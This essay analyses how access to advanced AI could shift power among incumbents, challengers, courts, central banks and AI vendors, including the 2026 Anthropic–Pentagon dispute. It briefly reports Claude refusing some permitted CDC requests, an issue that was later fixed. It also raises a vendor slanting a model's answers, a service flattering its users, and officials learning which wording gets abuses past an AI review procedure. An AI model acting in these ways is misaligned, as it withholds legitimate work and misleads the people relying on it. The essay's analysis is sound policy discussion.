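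American rules restrict the use of government resources in campaigns. The Hatch Act of 1939 bars most executive-branch employees from campaigning on duty or with government equipment, though it exempts the president and vice president. Congress also prohibits using official money, offices or staff time for campaigns. Members may send official mail at public expense, but they may not ask for votes in it and must stop mass mailings 60 days before an election in which they are running. In Britain, ministers may not use civil servants for party work, and departments limit their announcements in the weeks before an election.

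Rules against using government resources for campaigning work best on things other people can see, such as a leaflet or an aide knocking on doors during office hours. Staff can ask an AI a question in seconds without anyone outside the office knowing, and the answer can serve both government work and the campaign.

Suppose a member of the House has three versions of a bill on flood insurance and asks the official service which would be most popular in her district. The law on official mail expressly allows questionnaires about proposed legislation, so asking what constituents want looks like official business. The service combines the letters her office has received with public data and estimates (the figures here are invented) that 61 percent would support a flat subsidy, 54 percent a subsidy for poorer households and 48 percent a loan scheme. She introduces the flat subsidy.

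She has done what many people think a representative should do. She has also learned which promise to put in her advertisements, and her challenger would have to pay a pollster or rely on a public model to find out the same thing. If she continues, her questions become harder to justify:

| Her question | Official reason | Use in her campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Which version do most constituents want? | Representing the district | A free poll |
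| How should I describe it? | Explaining the bill in a newsletter | Wording for advertisements |
| Which version would win over undecided voters? | None, since she represents everyone | Choosing whom to target |
| How will my opponent attack it? | None, unless she means opponents of the bill | Preparing for a debate |

The service could refuse the last two questions. She could then ask for the strongest objections to the bill and a breakdown of support by age and neighbourhood, and her campaign could match that breakdown with its own list of voters.

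*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) describes a similar problem with AI that checks government decisions. In its formal model, some actions are clearly lawful, some clearly unlawful, and the rest open to dispute. A review procedure either passes or flags each one. The procedure has to give consistent results to be defensible, but consistency also lets people inside government learn what will pass. They can then use the procedure to make an abuse look lawful. The argument is theoretical and mostly concerns administrative decisions, but it applies well to a filter for campaign questions, because incumbents would have years to learn which wording worked.

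The president would have even less need to disguise the political use of government analysis. He has political advisers in the White House, and almost any question about how the public will react to a policy also bears on the next election.

### What oppositions get now

Since 1952, American presidents have usually offered the other party's nominee intelligence briefings before the election, though no law requires it. The briefings cover foreign threats but normally not covert operations. In 1960, John F. Kennedy publicly called for helping Cuban exiles, which led his opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, to believe that officials had told Kennedy about a secret plan to invade Cuba with exiles. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, denied telling Kennedy about the plan.

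An AI service would make such disputes more likely. A candidate could ask it whether the government planned to invade Cuba, and a refusal might reveal that there was something to hide. The candidate's questions could also reach officials who answer to the president. In 2024 Trump, then the challenger, said he would refuse briefings because officials would leak them and blame him. A candidate with that fear would be unlikely to share his plans with a government AI service.

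A 2010 law provides a better basis for access. It offers the main presidential candidates offices and equipment before the election so that they can prepare to govern. Major-party nominees qualify, as do other candidates who are on the ballot in enough states to win and have significant support in national polls. Challengers for Congress get nothing comparable.

British opposition parties hold talks with senior civil servants before a general election, once the prime minister authorises them. Shadow ministers, the opposition's spokespeople for each department, can ask how a department is organised and explain what they would change. The civil servants may ask about the party's plans but do not normally comment or give advice. If an official AI told a shadow health minister whether her plan to cut waiting lists would work, she would get far more help than these talks allow. Some countries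 already have budget offices that cost party programmes, but an AI could also suggest improvements.

British opposition parties in the House of Commons also get public funding, known as Short Money, for their parliamentary work. They could use it to rent a strong open-weight model, but they would still lack the health department's records. Money may be a smaller problem for them than access to such records. *Party finance* (Fisher 2025) describes how Labour exploited a financial advantage at the 2024 election, when it was still in opposition.

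### Cowen's puzzles about parties

If the majority in each house of Congress decided which members could use the service, a party that won the presidency and both houses could come close to the monopoly Cowen worried about in Marginal Revolution. Minority members without access would have little more analytical help than challengers have.

But these periods of full control are usually short. Since 1993, only one has lasted more than two years, under George W. Bush from 2003 to 2007. The Republicans' current one ends in January 2027. Gioino (2026), in *Voters were sick of incumbents*, counts their defeat in November as only the third time in 50 years that a party lost both chambers at once. A majority that expects to lose soon has a good reason to write access rules it would accept in opposition, but it would have less reason to do so if it thought the AI would keep it in power.

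Under British law, the official leader of the opposition, who gets a public salary, is the leader of the largest party in the Commons that opposes the government. The Speaker decides if there is any doubt. The law therefore recognises a group of MPs, not a party's headquarters or its members. The same rule would be sensible for an AI service because it would give access to the people who question ministers and not to campaign staff, although nothing would stop the two groups from talking.

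Founding a small party just to get access would not work under the rules for Short Money. A party qualifies only if it won at least two seats at the last general election, or one seat and more than 150,000 votes. Cowen also wonders about Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party. It cannot get Short Money because its MPs refuse to take their seats at Westminster, but in 2006 the Commons voted for a separate allowance for parties in its position. An AI service would need a similar decision, which would be harder to make if the service drew on secret files about Northern Ireland.

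Under proportional representation, small parties have more power, and the law often sets a higher threshold for group status. A group in Germany's Bundestag normally needs 5 percent of the members to receive full rights and funding. When Sahra Wagenknecht and nine other members left the Left Party in 2023, too few remained for it to qualify, and both camps ended up with a lower status. Such a split would be more damaging if access to the AI service also depended on group status.

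A small party can demand access if the government needs its votes. In 2017 the Democratic Unionist Party of Northern Ireland, with ten MPs, agreed to support Theresa May's minority government and secured £1 billion in extra spending for the region. It could also have asked for an AI service. But the party held no ministerial posts and later helped defeat May's Brexit agreement, so she would have been helping a future opponent.

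A party that leaves a governing coalition keeps what it learned in office but can no longer use the government's AI. Germany's Free Democrats ran the finance ministry until Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed their leader in November 2024, and they campaigned against his party that winter. If the government had used AI for its analysis, they could have left with forecasts that embarrassed Scholz, but these would soon have gone out of date.

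A party's questions to the government's AI could also reveal its plan to leave a coalition. The Free Democrats had an internal plan for leaving Scholz's coalition, which the press obtained afterwards. If they had used the government's AI to choose when to leave, anyone in Scholz's office who could read the logs might have found out beforehand. Coalition partners would therefore want separate accounts that the head of government could not inspect, or they would keep their most important questions for a private model.

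### What challengers did with public AI

Cheap public tools should help challengers most where staff are scarce. Three staffers for Saikat Chakrabarti, a Democratic House candidate in California, used AI to write replacements for nearly all of his campaign's paid software, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) describes what appears to be the same campaign. A two-person engineering team built a system that the campaign used to knock on more than 500,000 doors and make 1.5 million calls, at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. Any staffer could use Claude to ask about the results in plain language.

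Chakrabarti lost the race, which was for an open seat. He had been an early engineer at the payments company Stripe, so he was not typical of candidates with little money or technical help. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology and therefore has an interest in success stories. The case shows that a few people can now build tools a campaign once had to buy, but it doesn't show that building them helps challengers defeat incumbents.

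Advertising has become cheaper too. Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026) says that a basic television advertisement now costs hundreds of dollars to produce, which opens television to state legislative candidates who could not afford it before. Candidates still have to pay for airtime. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026), the political organiser Mark Meckler claimed, without offering data, that a candidate who uses AI well can make a commercial as good as one from a rival with $50 million. The precedent of social media is better documented. *Social Media and Political Contributions* found that new politicians gained more than experienced ones from opening a social media account.

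Chatbots may also reduce the advantage incumbents get when voters have never heard of the challenger. One Californian who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from uploaded his ballot to Claude and said this was the most informed voting he had ever done. Higher Ground Labs reports that the leading chatbots did well at listing all the candidates, and that 15 percent of voters planned to use one to learn about candidates. But Hindustan Times cites a study in which leading chatbots gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms. Such errors could most hurt little-known candidates with few reliable sources online.

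Some tools favour people who are already good at politics. At the event Guterman describes, the co-founder of DonorAtlas, which uses AI to research possible donors, admitted that it helps skilled fundraisers most: "We make the best better." Better-funded campaigns can also buy more AI. Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan paid $170,000 for a service that holds personalised text conversations with voters, and most challengers for the House could not spend that much on one tool.

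The clearest gap in AI use in 2026 was between the parties. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side would use AI much more than the other and that Republicans were best placed to do so. Higher Ground Labs later reported that Republicans were about 20 percentage points ahead in adoption. Republican campaigns and their allies also accounted for 88 percent of the $137 million spent airing advertisements with AI-generated content. Republicans might have lost even more seats without AI, but any gain from it was small compared with the national swing against them.

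Incumbents' defeats in primaries, where parties choose their candidates, don't settle the question either. Eleven House incumbents lost their primaries in 2026 (Ballotpedia, 2026), compared with four in 2024 (Ballotpedia, *United States House of Representatives elections, 2026*, 2026). But several states redrew their districts between the two elections, and at least one of the 11, Al Green of Texas, lost to another incumbent. Nobody has compared similar contests to find out whether AI helped the challengers.

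### How much better the official service must be

The effect on the incumbency advantage depends on three quantities. Let C be the votes a challenger gains from public AI, measured in percentage points, and let M be what a sitting member gains from the same tools. Let S be what the member gains in addition from an official service. The incumbency advantage grows only if

M + S > C

Suppose public AI is worth 1.5 points to a challenger with hardly any staff but only 0.5 to a member who already has researchers and pollsters. The official service would then have to add more than one point for the member to come out ahead. These numbers are invented, but one point is nearly as much as FairVote's estimate of the incumbency advantage in 2024. If casework made public AI worth more to members than to challengers, incumbents would gain even without an official service.

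A model a few months ahead of the public one would probably add little to S. In experiments, public AI persuaded strangers better than canvassers did, and a slightly better model would not tell a campaign much more about whom to call. Government records could add a lot. If a service could identify the households that would gain from the flood insurance bill, the member could write to them before her challenger knew who they were. American law generally bars members' offices from seeing individual tax returns, but a service that read the returns and named only the streets where most people would benefit could help her nearly as much.

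## What would access change for courts and central banks?

Good AI would help judges most with checking government agencies' technical claims. It would help them less against an executive that acts before they can rule or withholds the facts from them. A central bank needs its own forecasts, because whoever supplies them can influence interest rates without dismissing anyone. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court protected Federal Reserve governors from dismissal at will, but the ruling does not settle who controls the AI they use.

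### How judges use AI now

The office that administers the American federal courts answers to judges, not to the president. In July 2025 it gave courts interim guidance on AI, allowing judges and their staff to use it, telling them to check its output, and warning them against letting it decide cases. Each court can set its own policy. Congress funds the courts, which can now buy Claude at a discount available to all three branches of government.

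Courts' checks on AI-assisted work have sometimes failed. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew or replaced rulings that contained invented quotations or other errors. They told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. Judge Kevin Newsom used AI more openly in a 2024 case about a robbery sentence. He asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, and published his findings to supplement dictionary definitions.

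In England, the executive supplies judges' AI tools. The courts service is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, and judges can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official system. Under their guidance, judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. In 2025 a tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used Copilot to summarise documents in a dispute with the tax authority and had checked the summaries himself. So one part of the government was a party to the case and another provided the judge's software. Nobody suggested that this affected the result, but the arrangement would matter more if judges relied on AI for analysis.

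### A government with better AI than its opponent

Courts in Britain and the United States rely on each side to expose the other's mistakes. If the government has much better AI than a person contesting a deportation, the judge may never hear the best argument against the government. A judge with a good model could look for that argument, though models have done poorly in some tests of legal reasoning.

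The government would gain even more from choosing its cases well. The law professor Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that people and organisations that are often in court have an advantage over those who appear once, because they can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. The US government is in court more than anyone. An AI that predicted how each judge would rule could help the Justice Department choose which of forty similar cases to appeal, while a migrant with the same AI would still have only one case.

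A 2019 French law bans the reuse of judges' names from published rulings to analyse or predict how individual judges decide. Such a ban restrains private lawyers more easily than a government, which can study its own case files without publishing anything.

### Orders that arrive too late

Lisa Cook's case gives an idea of how fast a court can move when a case has excellent lawyers and national attention. President Trump told Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, on 25 August 2025 that he was removing her. She sued three days later, and a district court blocked the removal on 9 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). In those 15 days, an agency whose AI ended 2,000 people's benefits a day could have ended benefits for 30,000 people.

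Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but even an order that fast may not stop the government. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants, but they went on to El Salvador. Three months later the Supreme Court limited judges' power to protect people who had not sued, so each of the 30,000 might need to join a case to be protected.

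Giving judges the same AI as the agency would not fully close this gap, because both sides need time to answer. Requiring the government to warn people before it acts would do more. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the majority held that the president had to give Cook notice and some chance to respond before removing her. A similar rule for automated decisions would slow the government enough for a court to intervene.

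### Facts the executive holds

Courts normally judge a challenged regulation on a record that the agency compiled. AI makes it easier to compile a record that favours the agency's rule. Suppose 30 percent of the reasonable ways of analysing a pollution rule favour it, and the agency runs ten analyses that are independent of one another. The chance that at least one favours the rule is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If the agency files only that one, the judge sees a competent analysis and has no reason to suspect that the other nine exist. The National Archives' exemption for AI used for "personal convenience" could make discarded analyses harder to find.

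Judges have occasionally found that the government's stated reasons were false. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the internal record showed it was contrived. But in United States v. Reynolds (1953), when three widows sought the report on the military plane crash that had killed their husbands, the Court did not read the report before letting the Air Force keep it secret. When the report became public decades later, it described negligence and seemed to contain few secrets, if any. Better AI would not have helped the judges in Reynolds because they did not have the report to analyze.

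### Would judges defer less to agencies?

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024). In *Cook*, it applied *Loper Bright* to the president, saying that judges must interpret a law independently even when it gives the executive discretion.

Loper Bright concerned the meaning of laws, and judges still defer heavily to agencies on technical facts, such as how far smoke will travel or how many people a chemical will harm. Caputo's argument that AI could explain technical material and expose an agency's assumptions is strongest here. If judges defer because they can't follow the science, a tool that helps them follow it would remove that reason. The day before Loper Bright, the Supreme Court released an opinion on air pollution that repeatedly referred to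 nitrous oxide (laughing gas) when it meant nitrogen oxides. Any decent chatbot could have caught the mistake, which the Court corrected after publication.

But competence was only one reason for deference. In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court also said that judges have no constituency and should respect policy choices made by people who do. Whether a town should pay $50 million to prevent one death a year is partly a question about values, and access to a highly capable AI model wouldn't give a judge a better claim to answer it.

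The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made it easier for the president to remove commissioners. This strengthens the democratic case for deferring to agencies on policy, because commissioners are more answerable to an elected president, but it weakens the case for deferring to them on facts, because a commissioner who could lose her job over an unwelcome finding is a less reliable expert. Judges with good AI could reasonably defer more on policy and less on facts, although agencies will try to present policy choices as facts.

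Judges who rely on the same model can also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three appeal judges has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding a technical point. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three follow the same model, and it is wrong 10 percent of the time, the court will be too. An appeal to other judges who use that model would not help. If the agency had also used it to write the rule, the court's review would not check the agency's work.

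Using different models would reduce this risk, and so would letting the parties see what a judge had asked. American courts can already appoint their own expert witnesses, but both sides can question those witnesses, whereas they have no chance to correct an AI that a judge consults privately.

### Why a central bank needs its own forecasts

A central bank sets interest rates to control inflation. Governments often want lower rates than it does, because cheap borrowing helps growth before an election while the inflation may come afterwards. Many countries therefore let the central bank set rates independently. A change in rates takes a year or more to have much effect, so the bank's decision depends on a forecast.

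The economist John Taylor proposed a rule in 1993 that shows how much the forecast matters. In a version that uses forecast inflation, the recommended interest rate is

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here π is forecast inflation in percent, and y is how far, in percent, the economy's output is above its normal level. The first 2 is an estimate of the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. When π rises by one point, i rises by 1.5 points. A forecast that is too low by a sixth of a point therefore lowers the recommended rate by a quarter of a point, the size of a typical change. Central banks do not follow such rules mechanically, but a finance ministry that supplied the forecast could still get a rate cut by making an error too small to prove.

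The bank can't avoid this by taking its forecasts from the markets. Ben Bernanke, later the Fed's chair, and Michael Woodford explained why in 1997. If traders trust the bank to keep inflation at 2 percent, they will forecast 2 percent whatever shocks are coming, and a bank that looks only at their forecasts will see no reason to act.

### Who inside the Federal Reserve may ask?

Cowen asked whether access would go to the Fed's chair, to the committee that sets rates, or to the staff. The committee's twelve voting members are the seven governors, including the chair, and five of the twelve regional Fed bank presidents. The other presidents take part but don't vote. The staff currently prepare a common forecast, which members read before they meet.

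The stakes include interest rate decisions like the one the Fed's committee faced in late 2026. The Fed had raised its benchmark rate in September to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and investors expected another increase in December, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. WOKV's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* reports that the chair, Kevin Warsh, had argued that AI could make the economy more efficient and so allow lower rates, while many of his colleagues thought building data centres was raising prices.

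Suppose the Fed has an AI service and existing models forecast inflation of 2.9 percent. (The forecasts here are invented.)

If only the chair can use the service, he might tell it to assume rapid gains in efficiency and get an inflation forecast of 2.4 percent. Under Taylor's rule, the lower forecast reduces the recommended interest rate by 0.75 points, and he could use that to argue against an increase. His colleagues could outvote him, but they couldn't ask the service what happens if the efficiency gains come two years late. The president, who chooses the chair, would also gain influence over rates.

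If every member can question the AI service, one asks about chip prices and another about efficiency, and they arrive with forecasts ranging from 2.2 to 3.3 percent. By comparing these forecasts, they would see that they disagree mainly about how soon AI will pay off. But members might keep asking until they get the answer they want, and a service whose answers flatter its users would make this worse.

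If only the staff may ask, they could run the same model twice, once with early efficiency gains and once with late ones, and give everyone both results, 2.4 and 3.1 percent, at the same time. Members would then debate which is more likely and vote. This is closest to current practice. It gives the staff a lot of influence, but they may deserve it, since Christina and David Romer found in 2008 that the committee's forecasts added little useful information to the staff's.

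Even if members agreed on an inflation forecast, they could still vote differently. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that faster growth from AI could raise interest rates over time even if inflation fell, because companies would want to borrow more to invest. In Taylor's rule, this would raise the normal rate above 2 percent, and a rise to 2.75 percent would cancel the effect of the chair's lower inflation forecast.

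Giving staff access and letting any member order another run seems best. The main danger in the other arrangements is that members would vote on forecasts their colleagues could not examine.

### Leaked forecasts and better-informed traders

A trader who stole the bank's forecast could profit from it even if it was wrong, because the bank would probably act on it. One common futures contract pays about $41.67 for each hundredth of a percentage point between the Fed's average rate over a month and the rate traders expected. If traders see a 60 percent chance of a quarter-point increase, the contract's price already reflects 0.15 points. Someone who knows that the increase will happen gains the other 0.10, or about $417 a contract and $4.2 million on 10,000 contracts.

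Central banks already have leaks without AI. Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Richmond Fed in 2017 over his part in the disclosure of confidential information to a research firm that sold analysis to investors. In 2019 the Bank of England found that a supplier had been giving traders audio of the Bank's press conferences a few seconds early. An AI service would add another target, the log of questions staff had asked it. If staff spent a morning asking how banks would cope with a half-point rate increase, a trader who saw only the questions could guess that the central bank was considering one.

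Traders might instead build better models than the bank's. This would often do little harm, because prices would reflect good forecasts sooner and the bank can read prices too. Traders' better forecasts cost the public more when a government has promised to hold a price. In September 1992 Britain spent heavily trying to keep the pound within an agreed range against other European currencies, and failed. The Treasury later put the cost at £3.3 billion. Traders profited then without AI, but better forecasts would help them find other promises that a government can't keep.

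### Supervisors and the banks they supervise

The Fed also supervises banks, and while it waited for access to Mythos, JPMorgan was using the model. A supervisor that lacks a tool the bank has can't tell whether the bank has found all the flaws it should have, and has to trust the bank's report.

The same thing could happen with financial analysis. Supervisors test whether a bank has enough capital to survive an imagined recession. A bank with better AI could search for investments that do well in the official test but badly in recessions the test leaves out, so the bank would look safe to the supervisor. To catch this, the supervisor would need a model good enough to devise its own adverse scenarios, along with the bank's data, which it can usually demand.

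Lack of permission does not seem to be the main obstacle to using ordinary AI products. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many American banks, reported that it had found no unique barriers to using AI responsibly (Simon, 2025, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*). Banks also have trouble understanding AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's financial conduct regulator, 75 percent of firms used AI, but 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they used.

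### What central banks say about their own AI

The Federal Reserve has moved from caution about AI to general use. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) said that staff used AI for writing, coding and research. Governor Christopher Waller later said that all employees could use an internal AI platform and that using AI "is not optional", Banking Dive reported. He also described strict testing of models and said people remained accountable for decisions.

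Warsh expects AI to change monetary policy. In October 2026 he said that the Fed tortures its data with "old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend in inflation, and that AI would soon improve its forecasts, though he gave no date (24/7 Wall St., *Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made*, 2026). In November he said that staff had begun to model how AI might affect jobs and share prices, but stressed that these scenarios were illustrations, not predictions. He has also set up five task forces, each led by three outsiders he chose, to review how the Fed works. Those outsiders could also bring AI analysis to the chair before the committee sees it.

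The European Central Bank (ECB) has built AI tools for its bank supervisors. Athena searches and compares supervisory documents, and Heimdall screens questionnaires about people nominated to run banks. In a 2023 paper, ECB economists tested a machine-learning model of inflation and found it competitive with surveys of forecasters. The model's central forecasts followed the ECB's own quite closely, so it would have been more useful for checking the ECB's forecasts than for replacing them.

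The Bank of England had more basic problems. Bernanke's 2024 review of its forecasting found that important software was out of date and that its main economic model had serious shortcomings. That year, its chief data officer set out principles for staff using AI, including that they should understand and test it. A frontier model would be of limited use to a bank whose data systems could not supply reliable figures.

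### Who controls the Fed's tools?

In Slaughter, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to widen the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies. But in Cook, decided the same day, it voted five to four to uphold the law that lets him remove a Fed governor only "for cause". The Congressional Research Service calls the Fed the only exception so far to the general rule.

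The Supreme Court based the exception on history. Congress gave the country's early national banks independence from the president, and the majority thought the Fed continued that tradition. The majority did not fully define "cause", but said the threshold was substantial and depended on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's work. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds the historical argument thin, but expects the five-justice majority to last.

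Trump is still trying to remove Cook. He accuses her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. In October he set up a committee of three of his officials to question her in private for up to four hours. National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook* gave the hearing date as 14 December. Her lawyers said she would not attend and that the outcome was already decided, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

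AI analysis could make such accusations much easier to produce. The charge against Cook came from the head of a federal housing agency and rests on statements in mortgage documents. A president who could use AI to search every governor's mortgages, taxes and old job applications would probably find an error in most governors' records. The majority in Cook warned that without a high threshold, "any perceived or alleged misstep (past or present) could provide a ready pretext". Its test makes a trivial error less useful as grounds for removal, but a threat to publish one could still influence a governor's vote on interest rates.

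Neither ruling specifies who decides what AI the Fed may use. The Fed has some practical independence, because Congress does not control its budget and the Fed can buy commercial products with its own money. But it follows White House instructions on AI in several respects. *How Banks Can Manage Risk As AI Adoption Expands* (Dawson, Williams and Gopinathan, 2025) reports that the president's budget director told agencies, including the Fed's board, to "lean forward" in adopting AI. The Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum* says that a memorandum from the budget office directs the board to submit a plan every two years, though it also cites an act of Congress. On 30 October 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website, following a presidential order about the term.

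Access to a restricted model could affect interest rates, unlike filing plans or changing a name. If the administration kept the best forecasting model from the Fed, the protection in Cook would not obviously apply, because nobody would have been dismissed. The Fed could argue that this was political interference in monetary policy, which the majority said the founders had meant to prevent, but no court has ruled on such a claim. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* makes the broader point that presidents have other ways to press the Fed for lower rates.

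Bank supervision is less protected from presidential control. Brookings cites a footnote in Cook that accepts the Fed's existing enforcement powers but suggests that new powers only distantly related to monetary policy might not be protected. If Congress asked the Fed to approve the AI models that banks use, its governors might lose some protection in that role. The other federal bank supervisors don't set monetary policy and so lack this protection, which means a president could probably direct how they use AI by threatening to dismiss their leaders.

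The position differs in Europe. European Union treaties forbid governments to instruct the European Central Bank, and every member state must agree to any change in them. The Bank of England's independence rests on an ordinary Act of Parliament, which a government with a majority could amend. The Act already lets the Treasury take over rate decisions for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances. A Treasury with a much better forecast than the Bank's could find it easier to persuade Parliament that such circumstances had arrived.

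## Would the company that supplies the AI hold power over government?

An AI company has some power over any government that depends on its model, but less over the executive than over Congress, the courts or an opposition party. In 2026 the Trump administration excluded Anthropic from defence work because the company refused to allow two uses of its model Claude, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion. The other branches have no comparable way to punish a supplier.

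Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution whether a restricted AI service would create "a kind of 'fourth branch' of government." In 1937 a committee advising President Franklin Roosevelt called the independent regulatory commissions a "headless" fourth branch, because they made rules and decided cases without answering to him. An AI company has no such legal authority. It can't make laws, spend public money or order anyone to follow its model's advice, so it has power only if officials need the model and can't easily replace it.

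The company that supplies the AI can choose who gets the model, as Anthropic did with the first users of Mythos. It can limit what customers do with the model, either by contract or by training the model to refuse. It can also shape the model's answers, and officials are less likely to notice a slanted forecast than a refusal.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, most of which neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could pick and attack a target without a human deciding. Both limits already applied when the Pentagon awarded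 Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

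On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The second threat was at odds with the first, because it treated Claude as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

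Amodei refused two days later. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions," but said some uses were beyond what AI could do safely. On 27 February President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military," and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. He formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him to say he thought they were "very close" on new contract wording.

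Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim, after Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, change a model once the department was running it, or switch it off. Anthropic also could not enforce its two limits by technical means, because they existed only in the contract.

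The Pentagon had better reason to worry that Claude might refuse an order. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, though Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits, but a commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer.

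### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law had its own route for appeals. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the administration had punished the company for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

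| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the law it applied? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does that law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | To retaliate for its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, afterwards |
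| What happened to the designation? | Set aside | Upheld |

The appeals court read the word "manipulate" broadly. The law it applied covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The article points out that the same reasoning could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat," according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

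On free speech, the majority relied on timing. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept trying to buy more from it, according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The department acted only after Amodei's final refusal. Lin gave more weight to what officials said when they acted, including Michael's complaint that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Officials could have been responding to both the refusal and what the company said in the press, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle from the record.

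Lin's ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the broader restrictions, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands unless the court decides otherwise. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

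### Should a vendor be able to limit a government?

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the government may use AI. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and Congress can change the law on surveillance but not Anthropic's terms of service. People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike the next company's. For example, a supplier could refuse to let its model help enforce environmental law or investigate the supplier itself. Michael made a more practical point on CNBC on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026): "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?"

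These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to forbid defence contractors to use Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth first tried to do. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

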